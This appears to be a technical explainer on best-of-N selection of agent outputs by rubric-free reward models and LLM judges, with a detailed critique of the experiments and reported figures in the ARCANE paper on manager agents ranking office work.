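# Choosing the best of several agent outputs with a learned preference model and no rubric

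## How a supervisor picks one output from several

Best-of-N selection uses extra computation on a task to produce several outputs and keep one. A model or agent called the worker produces N independent outputs, called candidates, for the same request. A second model or agent, the supervisor, orders the candidates with a ranker, and the user receives only the one that ranks first. The ranker can be a model trained to give scores or a language model prompted to judge. In some systems it marks each candidate against a rubric, a written and usually weighted list of criteria for that one task. In rubric-free selection the ranker has no such list and relies on what it learned about quality in training. Developers use rubric-free selection because nobody has to write criteria for it, and researchers also use it as a baseline to test whether a rubric improves selection.

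### Sampling, scoring and picking

Suppose a finance team asks an agent for a quarterly report consisting of a spreadsheet with the three main financial statements and a two-page commentary. The job resembles those in GDPval, a benchmark of office work in which agents must produce finished files. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2025) compared supervisors with and without rubrics on GDPval. The agent attempts the report eight times from the same instructions and source files, without access to its other attempts. Language models choose each next word partly at random, so the attempts differ. One draft may eliminate a loan between two subsidiaries correctly while another counts it twice.

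The ranker then scores the drafts. It can read either the delivered files or the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's actions, tool results and final output. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a score-based verifier as a model that maps either an answer or a recorded run to a single number. For the quarterly report, a trajectory shows whether the agent opened the ledger before it typed a revenue figure, which the finished spreadsheet may not show, but the trajectory can be many times as long as the files.

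The supervisor returns the candidate with the highest score, discards the others, and edits nothing. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) writes the candidates as y(1), …, y(N) and their scores as s(1), …, s(N). Selection cannot produce a report better than the best draft in the pool. Aggregation methods can, because a model writes a new answer from several old ones.

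Choosing among several attempts can improve results a lot, even with strong workers. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agent tasks, Buvanesh and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra scores 13.0 percentage points higher, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 20.9 points higher, when at least one of five attempts has to succeed than when a single attempt does. A user gets the full gain only if the supervisor can identify a successful attempt whenever there is one.

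### Reward models and judges

A reward model is a network that takes a task and an output and returns a number. Developers usually train it on comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two drafts is better than to put a figure on either. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If the network gives drafts A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the model sets the probability that a person prefers A to

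P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training then adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become probable. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected).

A pair that the network orders correctly by one point has a loss of 0.31, and the same pair in the wrong order has a loss of 1.31, so training corrects the network mostly on the wrongly ordered pairs. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in production, gives the same loss function for a reward model that started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

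The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4.2 has meaning only relative to the scores of rival drafts. The training data record which draft won but not by how much. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how this can lead to a worse choice in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*. In their example, one candidate always earns 0.60, while another earns 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise nothing. The second wins more often, but the first is the better choice if average quality matters. Giving each draft a single score also forces the ranking to be consistent, so if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A must outrank C. Masters and colleagues cite critiques which find that real preferences often break this rule.

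Only the order of the scores matters when a supervisor uses a reward model to select an output. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of output pairs that it puts in the same order as the true reward does, and proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. But when developers use a reward model to train the worker, tiny gaps between its scores can make learning extremely slow, even if the order is perfect. How well a reward model works for training is therefore weak evidence of how well it selects outputs, and vice versa.

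The labels don't have to come from people. Lee and colleagues trained a ranker, ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs of machine-learning programs, each labelled by which program scored higher when run. On 12,438 held-out pairs, ForeCritic picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. Some of that lead came from overlap with the training data, which included all 26 tasks and many of the programs. On pairs in which both programs were new, its accuracy was 71.5%, still well above that of the general-purpose models.

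The other kind of ranker is a judge, a language model that receives the task and the candidates as text and is asked to rate or compare them. It doesn't need training on financial reports or on comparisons of them. Its preferences come from its general training, which includes both the text it learned to predict and the later tuning that made it a useful assistant. In the rubric-free baseline of Masters and colleagues, the supervisor is such a judge and ranks the finished outputs by "its own subjective preference model".

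The line between judges and reward models is not sharp. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters, some of which developers had fine-tuned specifically for judging. Unlike an ordinary reward model, a judge works in language, so it can give reasons for a verdict, and a developer can change what it looks for by changing the prompt. Changing a reward model's preferences requires retraining it.

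### Ratings, comparisons and lists

In pointwise scoring, the ranker rates each draft without seeing the others, so eight drafts take eight calls. A judge's ratings tend to bunch, however. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for ratings from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 distinct values, so that two answers to the same prompt tied in roughly two thirds of comparisons. The supervisor has to choose between tied drafts at random. A reward model seldom produces ties because it returns a continuous number.

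In pairwise ranking, the judge compares two drafts and picks the better one. A round-robin compares every pair, which takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons for N drafts. In their round-robin, Zhou and colleagues gave the winner of each comparison one point and the loser none, then kept the draft with the most points. Judges tend to favour a draft because of its position in the prompt, whether first or second. *ArenaRL* (2026), whose judge does use a rubric, guards against this by running each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons.

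A knockout tournament needs only N−1 matches, fewer than a round-robin, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best draft. Lee and colleagues calculate the risk in an idealised case where the best draft wins each match with probability p. It then wins a bracket of N drafts with probability p raised to the power log₂N. At p = 0.8 and eight drafts, that is 0.8³, or about 51%. In a round-robin, a draft can lose a match and still finish with the most points.

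In listwise ranking, the judge sees all the drafts in one prompt and either ranks them or picks a winner. This takes one call if the drafts fit in the prompt and the judge doesn't confuse them with each other. None of the judges that Zhou and colleagues considered could rank many responses in one step. By contrast, *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that listwise methods did best among the selection and merging methods it compared for agents.

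The calls differ in size as well as number. If each draft of the quarterly report is 10,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models read text), one round of ranking uses the following numbers of tokens, excluding the task description and the judge's output.

| Way of ranking | Calls for N drafts | Calls at N = 8 | Calls at N = 16 | Draft tokens read at N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
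| Pointwise | N | 8 | 16 | 80,000 |
| Knockout | N−1 | 7 | 15 | 140,000 |
| Round-robin, one order | N(N−1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 560,000 |
| Round-robin, both orders | N(N−1) | 56 | 240 | 1,120,000 |
| Listwise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80,000 |

Buvanesh and colleagues propose a compromise between scoring each candidate alone and judging all of them in one call. They shuffle the N candidates into groups of K, have the model score each group in one call, and repeat this M times with new groups. This takes MN/K calls, compared with MN for scoring each candidate alone M times. They tried groups of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on mathematics and coding problems. Scoring candidates together ranked them better than scoring them alone, apparently because the model could compare them, but groups of eight brought back some systematic error on the coding problems. Whether comparison picks better outputs than rating, and by how much,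 varies with the judge and the task.

The same experiments show that repeating a judgment corrects only some ranking errors. Suppose a ranker compares one correct and one incorrect answer, and let p be the probability that it puts the incorrect one on top. Buvanesh and colleagues split this error into bias, p², and variance, p(1−p). Averaging more ratings drives p towards zero if the ranker tends to favour the correct answer, but towards one if it tends to favour the incorrect answer. By extrapolation, they estimate that bias makes up 91% to 99% of the ranking error as computation grows. They tested two fairly small models judging their own answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to other rankers. It probably still holds for other rankers that reading the eight drafts again will settle a close call but will not correct a consistent preference for the wrong kind of report.

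### What "without a rubric" means

Every ranker applies criteria of some sort. What varies is how much of them anyone has written down, and there are three levels.

At the lowest level, the prompt contains no criteria. A standard reward model receives only the task and the output. Similarly, a judge may be given only eight reports and asked which is best. If the judge marks down a draft for a missing cash-flow note, that preference comes from its training.

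A judge with generic criteria is one level up. Landesberg's rating prompt, which is typical, asks the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. These criteria would apply equally to a poem, a recipe or a set of accounts. They guide the judge a little, perhaps away from rewarding charm, but they don't specify what completeness requires of the report being judged.

The top level is the task-specific rubric. Masters and colleagues define it as a set of criteria c(j) with weights w(j) that add up to one. A verifier, which can be a piece of code or another model, gives each criterion a mark v(j) between 0 and 1, and the candidate's score is the weighted sum

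score = Σ w(j) · v(j).

For the quarterly report, a rubric might give weight 0.3 to the presence of all three statements, 0.5 to whether closing cash agrees with the balance sheet and the loans between subsidiaries cancel out, and 0.2 to whether the commentary explains the fall in margin. A draft with marks of 1, 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.78, and a reader can see that most of the lost points were for reconciliation. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say a rubric's criteria must be explicit, organised in relation to one another, separable into independent units, and open to checking one by one. A prompt that lists four virtues makes its criteria explicit but does little to meet the other three requirements.

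Rubric-free selection covers judges given no criteria and judges given only generic ones, though usage of the term "rubric" varies. Chen and colleagues note that educational assessment counts even a single overall verdict as a "holistic" rubric, but they treat it as a precursor. Weights alone are not enough to make a rubric either. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), a proposal for agents that manage workflows, assigns finance work weights of 25–30% for compliance, 20–25% for quality and 15% for speed. These weights set priorities for a whole field of work, so a judge would still need to know what compliance requires of the particular document.

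The levels also differ in how much work they take to set up. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) limits its main comparison to general-purpose judges with neither a reference answer nor a rubric, because trained reward models require human preference labels and rubric methods require someone to design the rubric. A fair test of rubric-free selection should take into account the work saved by not designing a rubric, and should consider that a poor result may be due to the particular ranker rather than the missing rubric.

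### Yardsticks and the recovered share

A selected draft may be good simply because the worker is good, so it has to be compared with a baseline. The simplest baseline is a single attempt, which is what the user would have had without best-of-N. Another is one of the N candidates picked at random. The two have the same expected quality if the single attempt comes from the same sampling process, but they differ if it uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next word. Zhou and colleagues compare judges against the greedy answer because it is often better than a sampled one. A ranker can therefore beat random selection and still do worse than a single greedy attempt.

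Majority vote, or self-consistency, needs no ranker. The system samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer. This works for a sum, where five of eight attempts may give the same number, but not for financial reports, because all eight will differ. Where voting is possible, it is a strong baseline. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared voting with pointwise and pairwise selection on coding and tool-use tasks. Voting did best of the three with few candidates and levelled off at 8 and 16. None of the three matched an oracle that always picks the best candidate, and neither did GPT-5 as an outside verifier.

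Oracle selection keeps the candidate that is truly best. No deployed supervisor can do it, since it requires the true quality of every draft, but an experimenter who has graded all eight can calculate it afterwards. It is the ceiling for any ranker on that set, as random selection is the floor for any useful one. Landesberg puts a ranker between them with a ratio that he names recovery, here the recovered share:

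recovered share = (selected − random) / (oracle − random).

Each term is an average over tasks. The recovered share is zero if the ranker only matched random selection, one if it always found a best draft, and negative if it did worse than random selection. The result depends on the baseline. Suppose random selection scores 0.55, the greedy answer 0.60, the ranker's choice 0.65 and the oracle 0.85. The recovered share is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Zhou and colleagues' measure uses the greedy answer as the baseline and gives 0.05/0.25, or 20%, for the same choices.

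The recovered share can be low even when a ranker does reasonably well on the usual check, the correlation between its scores and the true ones across a whole dataset. Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 within a single prompt, and the recovered share was 21.0%. Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, since some tended to get good answers and others bad ones, and GPT-5's scores reflected this. Those differences don't help a supervisor choose between answers to the same prompt. For example, knowing that consolidated accounts are hard doesn't help a supervisor pick the best of eight drafts of one report.

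Landesberg's four answers came from two Llama models with different system prompts, so they probably varied more than repeated attempts by one worker would. In his pilot with several samples from one generator, the recovered share was 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so this result is little more than a reason for caution.

### How much gain to expect

A simple model gives the expected gain from choosing a draft by its score. Suppose a worker's drafts for one task are independent, and their true quality has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the ranker's scores and true quality are jointly normal, with correlation ρ within that task. A draft whose score is Z standard deviations above average then has an expected quality of μ + ρσZ, so each additional standard deviation of score raises expected quality by only ρ standard deviations.

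The supervisor keeps the draft with the largest Z. Write m(N) for the expected largest value among N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected quality of the chosen draft is then μ + ρσ·m(N), and a random draft has expected quality μ, so

expected gain over a random pick = ρ · σ · m(N).

Lee and colleagues prove this result and point out that animal and plant breeders have long used the same equation to predict the response to selection. The factor m(N) is the integral of z·N·φ(z)·Φ(z)^(N−1) over all z, where φ and Φ are the normal density and distribution function. It equals about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. Doubling the pool from eight to sixteen therefore doubles the cost of running the worker but raises the gain by about a quarter.

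For an oracle, ρ is 1 and the gain is σ·m(N). Dividing one gain by the other leaves ρ, so in this idealised setting the recovered share equals the within-task correlation. Landesberg derives the same identity, and his data fit it fairly closely. GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27, which implies a recovered share of 27%, but he observed 21.0%. He attributes the shortfall to ties and to departures from the normal model. On a smaller sample of 500 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered 23.8%, while GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4%.

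Suppose a worker writes eight drafts of the quarterly report, with quality scored from 0 to 1 and averaging 0.60. If σ is 0.10 and ρ is 0.5, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.10 × 1.42, or 0.071, so the chosen report averages 0.67. With a much weaker ranker, at ρ = 0.1, the gain drops to 0.014. The gain is also 0.014 if ρ stays at 0.5 but the worker writes nearly the same report every time, so that σ is 0.02.

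| Spread of the drafts (σ) | Correlation (ρ) | Pairs ranked correctly | Gain over random, N = 8 | Oracle's gain, N = 8 | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.071 | 0.142 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 53% | 0.014 | 0.142 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.014 | 0.028 | 50% |

An experiment whose averages are uncertain by ±0.02 would show no gain in either of the last two cases. The causes differ, so one case needs a better ranker and the other needs more varied drafts. Experimenters cannot distinguish the two cases from the selected and random scores alone. They also need the oracle's score, so a best-of-N result that shows no gain is hard to interpret unless they have graded all the candidates.

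The column of correctly ranked pairs uses the formula pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which Lee and colleagues prove under the same assumptions. The formula also helps in interpreting published accuracy figures. A judge that ranks 61.5% of pairs correctly has a ρ of about 0.35, and one that ranks 79.4% correctly has a ρ of about 0.80. The weaker judge would need 907 candidates to match the gain that the better one gets from 8.

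None of this should be taken as a forecast for a real agent. The formula assumes that quality is normally distributed, but quality on a 0-to-1 scale has a maximum, and many agent tasks simply pass or fail. A judge that compares pairs may make inconsistent choices, leaving no single score per output from which to calculate a correlation. The formula also keeps ρ constant however many drafts the worker produces, so the predicted gain never stops growing. In practice, a ranker can be least accurate on the outputs it scores highest, and past some point choosing from more drafts can lower true quality, which is called overoptimisation.

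## A manager agent ranking office work without a rubric

Masters and colleagues designed ARCANE so that people could read and change what an agent is working towards. A language model writes a rubric for each task, and the person who wants the work can edit the criteria or their weights. One baseline in their experiments was best-of-N without a rubric. The mean quality of its chosen output was 0.58 with either one or eight candidates, whereas with their best learned rubric it rose from 0.62 to 0.74. This is weaker evidence against selection by unwritten criteria than it looks, because the rubric did more than select in this experiment and some of the published figures are hard to reconcile.

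### Stakeholder, manager and worker

ARCANE has a stakeholder, a manager and a worker. The stakeholder wants the work done and has a true utility U*, which scores any output from 0 to 1. The manager reads the task, asks the stakeholder questions, drafts a rubric and revises it after feedback. The worker then does the job, using 40 tools for tasks such as editing spreadsheets, running Python and drawing charts. In the experiments, a language model played the stakeholder, the manager was Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and the appendices list GPT-5 as the worker.

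Masters and colleagues kept 219 tasks from GDPval, training on 175 and holding out 44 for evaluation. Expert annotators wrote a "gold" rubric for each task, with 9 to 12 criteria divided into three stages. The gate stage checks that the right files exist and have the right structure, the verification stage checks facts and arithmetic, and the quality stage covers things like tone and usefulness. Verification was meant to carry 40–50% of the weight and the other two stages 20–30% each. The gold rubric for a healthcare financial report, for example, gives 10 points out of 100 for a valid Word file, 20 for revenue totals that match the source and 10 for a professional tone. Code checks about a quarter of the 2,601 criteria, and language models judge the rest. An output's true utility is its score on the gold rubric.

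The manager learned to write rubrics in two steps. It first imitated example conversations and gold rubrics, which produced the supervised model. Then, in reinforcement learning, it wrote four rubrics for a task, and a worker produced an output under each. The reward for each rubric was the true utility of its output, minus penalties for questioning the stakeholder and for checking the criteria. Asking one question reduced the reward by about 18%, and asking ten reduced it by about 60%. This second step rewards a rubric for guiding a worker well but doesn't directly reward it for ranking finished outputs correctly.

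### Returns with one draft and with eight

In the baseline, the manager has no contact with the stakeholder. The workers receive only the task description, and the manager ranks their outputs by its own preferences. In the other three configurations, every worker receives a rubric before it starts, and the outputs are then ranked using that rubric. The rubric comes from the supervised model, the reinforcement-trained model or the expert annotators.

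| Source of the rubric | Mean return, N = 1 | Mean return, N = 8 | Gain from eight drafts | Lead over no rubric, N = 1 | Lead over no rubric, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Supervised model | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Reinforcement-trained model | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Gold rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

With one draft there is nothing to select, so any lead at N = 1 comes from guidance. Reading the gold rubric, which was also the marking scheme, raised the quality of the worker's draft by 0.12. The two learned rubrics added little at N = 1, and most of their lead appeared only with more drafts.

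That later lead may come at least partly from greater variation among the drafts, rather than from better selection. A worker given a rubric with twelve requirements can succeed or fail on each one. If guided drafts differ more from one another as a result, any competent ranker will gain more from choosing among them.

### Why eight drafts gained nothing

The Gaussian formula gives the gain as ρσ·m(N), so the baseline's zero gain means that the ranker's correlation with true quality (ρ) or the spread in the drafts' quality (σ) was close to zero, or that both were small.

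In the gold-rubric row, the ranking uses the same utility that measures the result, so ρ is 1, and a gain of 0.11 implies that σ is about 0.077. If the unguided drafts varied as much, the best of eight would have averaged about 0.69, and even a mediocre ranker with ρ = 0.3 would have reached 0.61. A gain below 0.01 could disappear in rounding, but with that σ the gain would be so small only if ρ were below about 0.09. A fairly good ranker with ρ = 0.5 would also gain less than 0.01 if σ were below 0.014.

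The ranker may have been weak. If the manager did the ranking itself, as the baseline's description indicates, an 8-billion-parameter model was comparing GPT-5's office work. The manager's supervised training used a context of 32,000 tokens, which would leave about 4,000 tokens per draft if all eight went into one prompt. The drafts may also have been nearly identical, because the same model worked from the same prompt each time and the settings specify a fixed random seed. But the seed was also fixed for the guided workers, whose results improved with more drafts, so the seed alone can't explain the flat row.

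Masters and colleagues don't report the oracle's score on the unguided drafts or any measure of how well the baseline's ranker ordered them, so it's unclear from their results whether the ranker was weak or the drafts were all similar. They don't give the ranking prompt either. The home page of Deepflow Research's *Manager Agent Gym*, a platform for manager agents that accompanies an earlier paper by Masters and others, explains how to run simulated workflows but gives no prompt for ranking finished outputs.

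An appendix defines the primary metric as the maximum true return among the outputs, max U*(y(i)), which would change what the whole table measures. Taken literally, this means an oracle selects the best output and no ranker affects the result. But the main text describes managers that rank outputs, and reports an average true return. If the literal definition applies to every row, the best of eight unguided drafts was hardly better than a typical one, and the gains in the other rows measure how much guided drafts vary. If it applies only to the guided rows, the table compares an oracle with an ordinary ranker. The natural reading is that the table scores the output each manager chose, but the appendix contradicts this.

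### Other differences between the rows

In practice, changing the source of the rubric guidance also changes several other things, although Masters and colleagues write that the configurations differ only in that source.

The rubric guides both the workers and the ranking, so the comparison at N = 8 can't separate its effect on the work from its effect on selection. The manager that writes the rubric also has information the baseline manager lacks, because it talks to a simulated stakeholder whose feedback reflects the true utility. The rubric can carry that information into both the work and the ranking. A human manager who had spoken to the client would probably pick better drafts even without a checklist.

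The model that reads the drafts seems to change as well. Code checks and a larger judge model, which can view rendered spreadsheets and PDFs, evaluate the rubric criteria. Masters and colleagues label the baseline only "LLM-Judged" and don't name its language model. If the ranker was Qwen3-8B in one row and GPT-4.1 with code checks in the others, part of the difference at N = 8 is due to model size.

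The paper is inconsistent about which models filled which roles. The limitations section calls the baseline's worker Qwen-3, but the appendices say that every configuration used GPT-5. Most likely, "worker" is a slip for "manager". If the unguided worker was Qwen-3, the smaller model, the rows would not be comparable. The main text also says that the models checking criteria came from different families than the workers, to prevent a model from favouring output from its own family. But the appendices name GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4.1 in another, and both come from the same developer as GPT-5.

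The published uncertainties are a worse problem. The table gives standard deviations "across evaluation tasks", and for the no-rubric row these are 0.01 at N = 1 and 0.02 at N = 8. A standard deviation of 0.01 would put nearly all 44 tasks between 0.56 and 0.60, which seems unlikely for such different kinds of office work. The guided rows have 0.09 to 0.12 at N = 1 and 0.03 at N = 8. The figures can't all be standard errors of the mean either, because a standard error of 0.12 over 44 tasks would need a standard deviation of about 0.8, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1.

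Comparing the two learned rubrics gives another reason to doubt the label. At N = 8, the reinforcement-trained rubric scored higher on 22 tasks and the supervised one on 19, with three ties. If the scores in both rows had a standard deviation of 0.03 around means 0.064 apart, the better rubric would have won at least six tasks in seven, assuming roughly normal scores. The split was nearly even, so scores on individual tasks varied far more than the table suggests. The reinforcement-trained rubric's advantage came mainly from large margins on some tasks. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of the margins, gives p = 0.018 for the difference.

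The size of that difference is also uncertain. The two means, 0.7460 and 0.6817, differ by 0.064, but the reported mean per-task improvement is 0.044. If both figures cover the same 44 tasks, they must be equal, because the mean of the differences is the difference of the means. The 0.044 could be a median, or one of the figures could come from another run. The learned rubrics probably did differ, but the exact margin is unreliable.

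If the baseline's two uncertainties, 0.01 and 0.02, are independent standard errors, the difference between its means has a standard error of about 0.022, and a true gain of 0.04 would be compatible with the data. With σ at 0.077, ρ could then be as high as about 0.4, which is better than the 0.27 that Landesberg found for GPT-5 as a judge. Under this reading, the experiment can't rule out a moderately useful rubric-free ranker.

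### The ranking scores

Masters and colleagues used normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from research on search engines, to test how well their rubrics order drafts. NDCG divides each draft's true score by log₂(i+1), where i is its place in the ranking, then adds up the results and divides the sum by what a perfect ranking would give. A perfect order scores 1, and mistakes near the top lower the score the most.

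Each system produced eight drafts per task under its own rubric and ranked them with that rubric. The reinforcement-trained rubric scored 0.872 on average and the supervised one 0.810. A third rubric, which the untrained base model wrote from the task description without talking to the stakeholder, scored 0.800. The test left out the no-rubric ranker, although including it would have needed only one more run over the existing drafts.

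The scores are also hard to interpret without knowing what a random order would score. Suppose that eight drafts have a mean quality of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.08, which is roughly what the returns imply. Under the published formula, a random order would score about 0.96, and an exactly reversed order would still score about 0.92. All three rubrics scored below 0.92. So either the drafts varied far more within a task than the returns suggest, or the true scores were rescaled before the measure was computed. If the worst draft of each task was set to 0 and the best to 1, for instance, a random order would score about 0.81. Only the reinforcement-trained rubric would then have ranked drafts clearly better than chance, and the supervised rubric's rise from 0.59 to 0.68 would be hard to attribute to good selection.

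Masters and colleagues describe the trained rubric as approaching the oracle's ordering, but these numbers can't support that claim. Best-of-N depends on the top of the ranking, and a smaller result from the same test suggests little improvement there. No system put the top three drafts in perfect order on every task, and the average number of rank swaps among the top drafts fell only from 2.20 to 2.13 per task.

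The weak score of the base model's rubric fits other evidence that a rubric written from the task description alone may not help much. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) compared judges with and without model-written rubrics on pairs of answers, and found that rubrics written without seeing sample answers could lower a judge's accuracy. Accuracy with these rubrics ranged from 41.5% to 56.7% across four settings, where guessing would give 50%. A recursive procedure that expands the rubric from about 7 criteria to about 20 raised the range to 63.5–72.6%. ARCANE's experiments don't show whether its base-model rubric was worse than no rubric, because the comparison that tested it left out the rubric-free ranker.

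The effect of reinforcement training also varied by field. The ranking score rose by 12.5% on legal and compliance tasks and by 11.5% on content and communication, hardly changed on data analysis, and fell by 8.1% on operational tasks. Masters and colleagues conjecture that training helps most where quality has many dimensions and is hard to specify in advance. Each figure is based on few tasks, since only 44 were spread across these fields.

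### A rubric as the measure of quality

The true utility in ARCANE is a rubric score, so a ranker that applies similar criteria has an advantage that may be unrelated to the quality of the work. The learned rubrics came from a model trained on 175 gold rubrics of the same type, and they closely match their structure. If the baseline manager prefers a memo because its argument is clearer, the manager gets credit for that preference only if the gold rubric rewards clarity.

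In *GDPval* (2025), experts from the relevant occupation compared and ranked unlabelled outputs for the same request, which took over an hour per comparison. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader trained to imitate their comparisons agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts' comparisons are noisy, but they don't favour rankers that use a checklist. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates how long tasks take people, had a language model mark GDPval outputs on a five-point rubric and calls this "at best a proxy" for the experts' pairwise preferences.

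*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise judgment on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote work products at three levels of quality, set by varying the prompt. Practising lawyers marked some of these against expert-written rubrics and compared others in pairs. The pairwise judgments recovered the intended order of quality with a mean rank correlation of 0.908 per task, against 0.150 for the rubrics, and took less than half the time. The gap was smaller for individual judgments, with 66.9% correct for pairwise comparisons and 54.2% for rubrics. Language models acting as graders showed the same pattern.

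This doesn't prove that ARCANE's gold rubrics are poor. Yang and colleagues constructed the intended order themselves, though an experienced lawyer reviewed it, and different rubrics might have matched it better. But legal and compliance work is also where ARCANE's trained rubric gained the most agreement with the gold rubric, and JudgmentBench gives a reason to check such agreement against expert comparisons before calling it an improvement in quality. A second, independent measure of quality would show whether the baseline's choices were better than 0.58 suggests or just as bad.

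### What the calibration theorem allows

ARCANE's theory is more favorable to rubric-free ranking than its experiments are. ARCANE proves in an appendix that the final ranking need not depend on whether a stakeholder scores outputs one at a time, chooses between two, or picks the best from a list. A rubric total is one way of scoring a single output.

For each form, the proof defines a target for the scorer to predict. With single scores, the target is the expected score. With pairwise choices, it is the Bradley–Terry probability that the stakeholder prefers A to B, with β(U*(A) − U*(B)) in place of the difference in scores. β measures how consistently the stakeholder's choices follow the true utilities. Training uses a strictly proper loss, whose expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the target. Squared error is strictly proper for expected scores, and logarithmic loss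 is strictly proper for probabilities.

Suppose two drafts have utilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and β is 5. A model trained on single scores should learn to predict 0.8 and 0.6. In the choice data, the first draft wins 73% of the time, so a model trained on choices minimizes its loss by predicting 73%, which requires a score difference of 1. The two models use different scales, but both rank the first draft higher.

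The same argument holds in general. In each case, only the correct target minimizes expected loss, so a scorer reaches the lowest possible average loss only if it gives the correct target in almost every case. If the model class contains such a scorer, then every scorer in the class with the lowest average loss is also correct in almost every case. Because the targets increase with true utility, these scorers rank outputs as the stakeholder would.

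So in principle, a rubric-free reward model trained on comparisons can choose exactly the drafts that a perfect rubric would choose. Writing down the criteria would not improve the ranking, though it would still let people inspect and edit it. In practice, this result depends on the theorem's assumptions, two of which are hard to meet.

The first condition is coverage, which means the scorer must train on the same distribution of outputs that it will later rank. Masters and colleagues warn that changing the number of samples, the temperature or the sampler can alter the scorer's behaviour. A general-purpose judge trained on preferences between chat answers fails this condition if it has to rank spreadsheets. Rubric guidance can also violate it, because a worker given a rubric produces different drafts from one without a rubric.

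The second is realizability, which means that some setting of the model's parameters must reproduce the targets exactly. A rubric satisfies this only if a dozen weighted marks can capture everything the stakeholder cares about. A neural network is more flexible, but it has to learn to detect when two totals in a large workbook disagree, whereas with a rubric a line of code can do that check.

The theorem also concerns the lowest possible loss over the whole distribution, in effect with unlimited data. It doesn't establish which kind of ranker learns faster from 175 tasks, and a rubric may well need fewer examples because each criterion already expresses a general point. Most importantly, the theorem applies to a scorer trained on the stakeholder's preferences. The baseline manager had no such training, so its failure doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem doesn't support the reinforcement-trained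 manager either, because its training maximised the workers' returns rather than fitting a scorer to observed preferences.

A ranker trained for the task would have been a fairer comparison for the learned rubrics. Masters and colleagues acknowledge not comparing ARCANE with generative reward models, which are language models trained on preference data to write out their judgments. They interpret the baseline more narrowly, as evidence that ordinary preference training doesn't let a model adapt to a particular stakeholder at the time of use. That claim is reasonable for a generic judge, but it leaves open how well a rubric-free ranker would do after training on the same 175 tasks.

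### Separating guidance from selection

A better experiment would give the worker each task sixteen times, eight with only the description and eight with both the description and the learned rubric. Graders would mark all sixteen drafts without knowing which were written with the rubric, and every ranker would order both sets. The table fills in the published means for the reinforcement-trained rubric, assuming they are scores for the drafts each manager chose.

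| Way of choosing from eight drafts | Drafts written without the rubric | Drafts written with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Rubric-free ranker | 0.58 | not published |
| Learned rubric as ranker | not published | 0.74 |
| Best draft (oracle) | not published | not published |

The random picks use the N = 1 results, and the difference between them is the effect of guidance. The effect of selection is the difference between rows within one column, but neither column has both rankers. ARCANE's main comparison is between 0.58 and 0.74, two scores that differ in both the drafts and the ranker.

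For rubric-free selection, the most important missing cell is the one in the first column, the learned rubric's score on the unguided drafts. If the learned rubric and the oracle both stayed near 0.58 on those drafts, the baseline's problem would be that its drafts are too similar. If the learned rubric reached 0.65, the problem would be the ranker. The same model should read the drafts with and without the rubric, so that nothing else changes. Another useful comparison would be a ranker that reads the conversation with the stakeholder but writes no rubric, because the benefit may come from the information in the conversation rather than the list of criteria.

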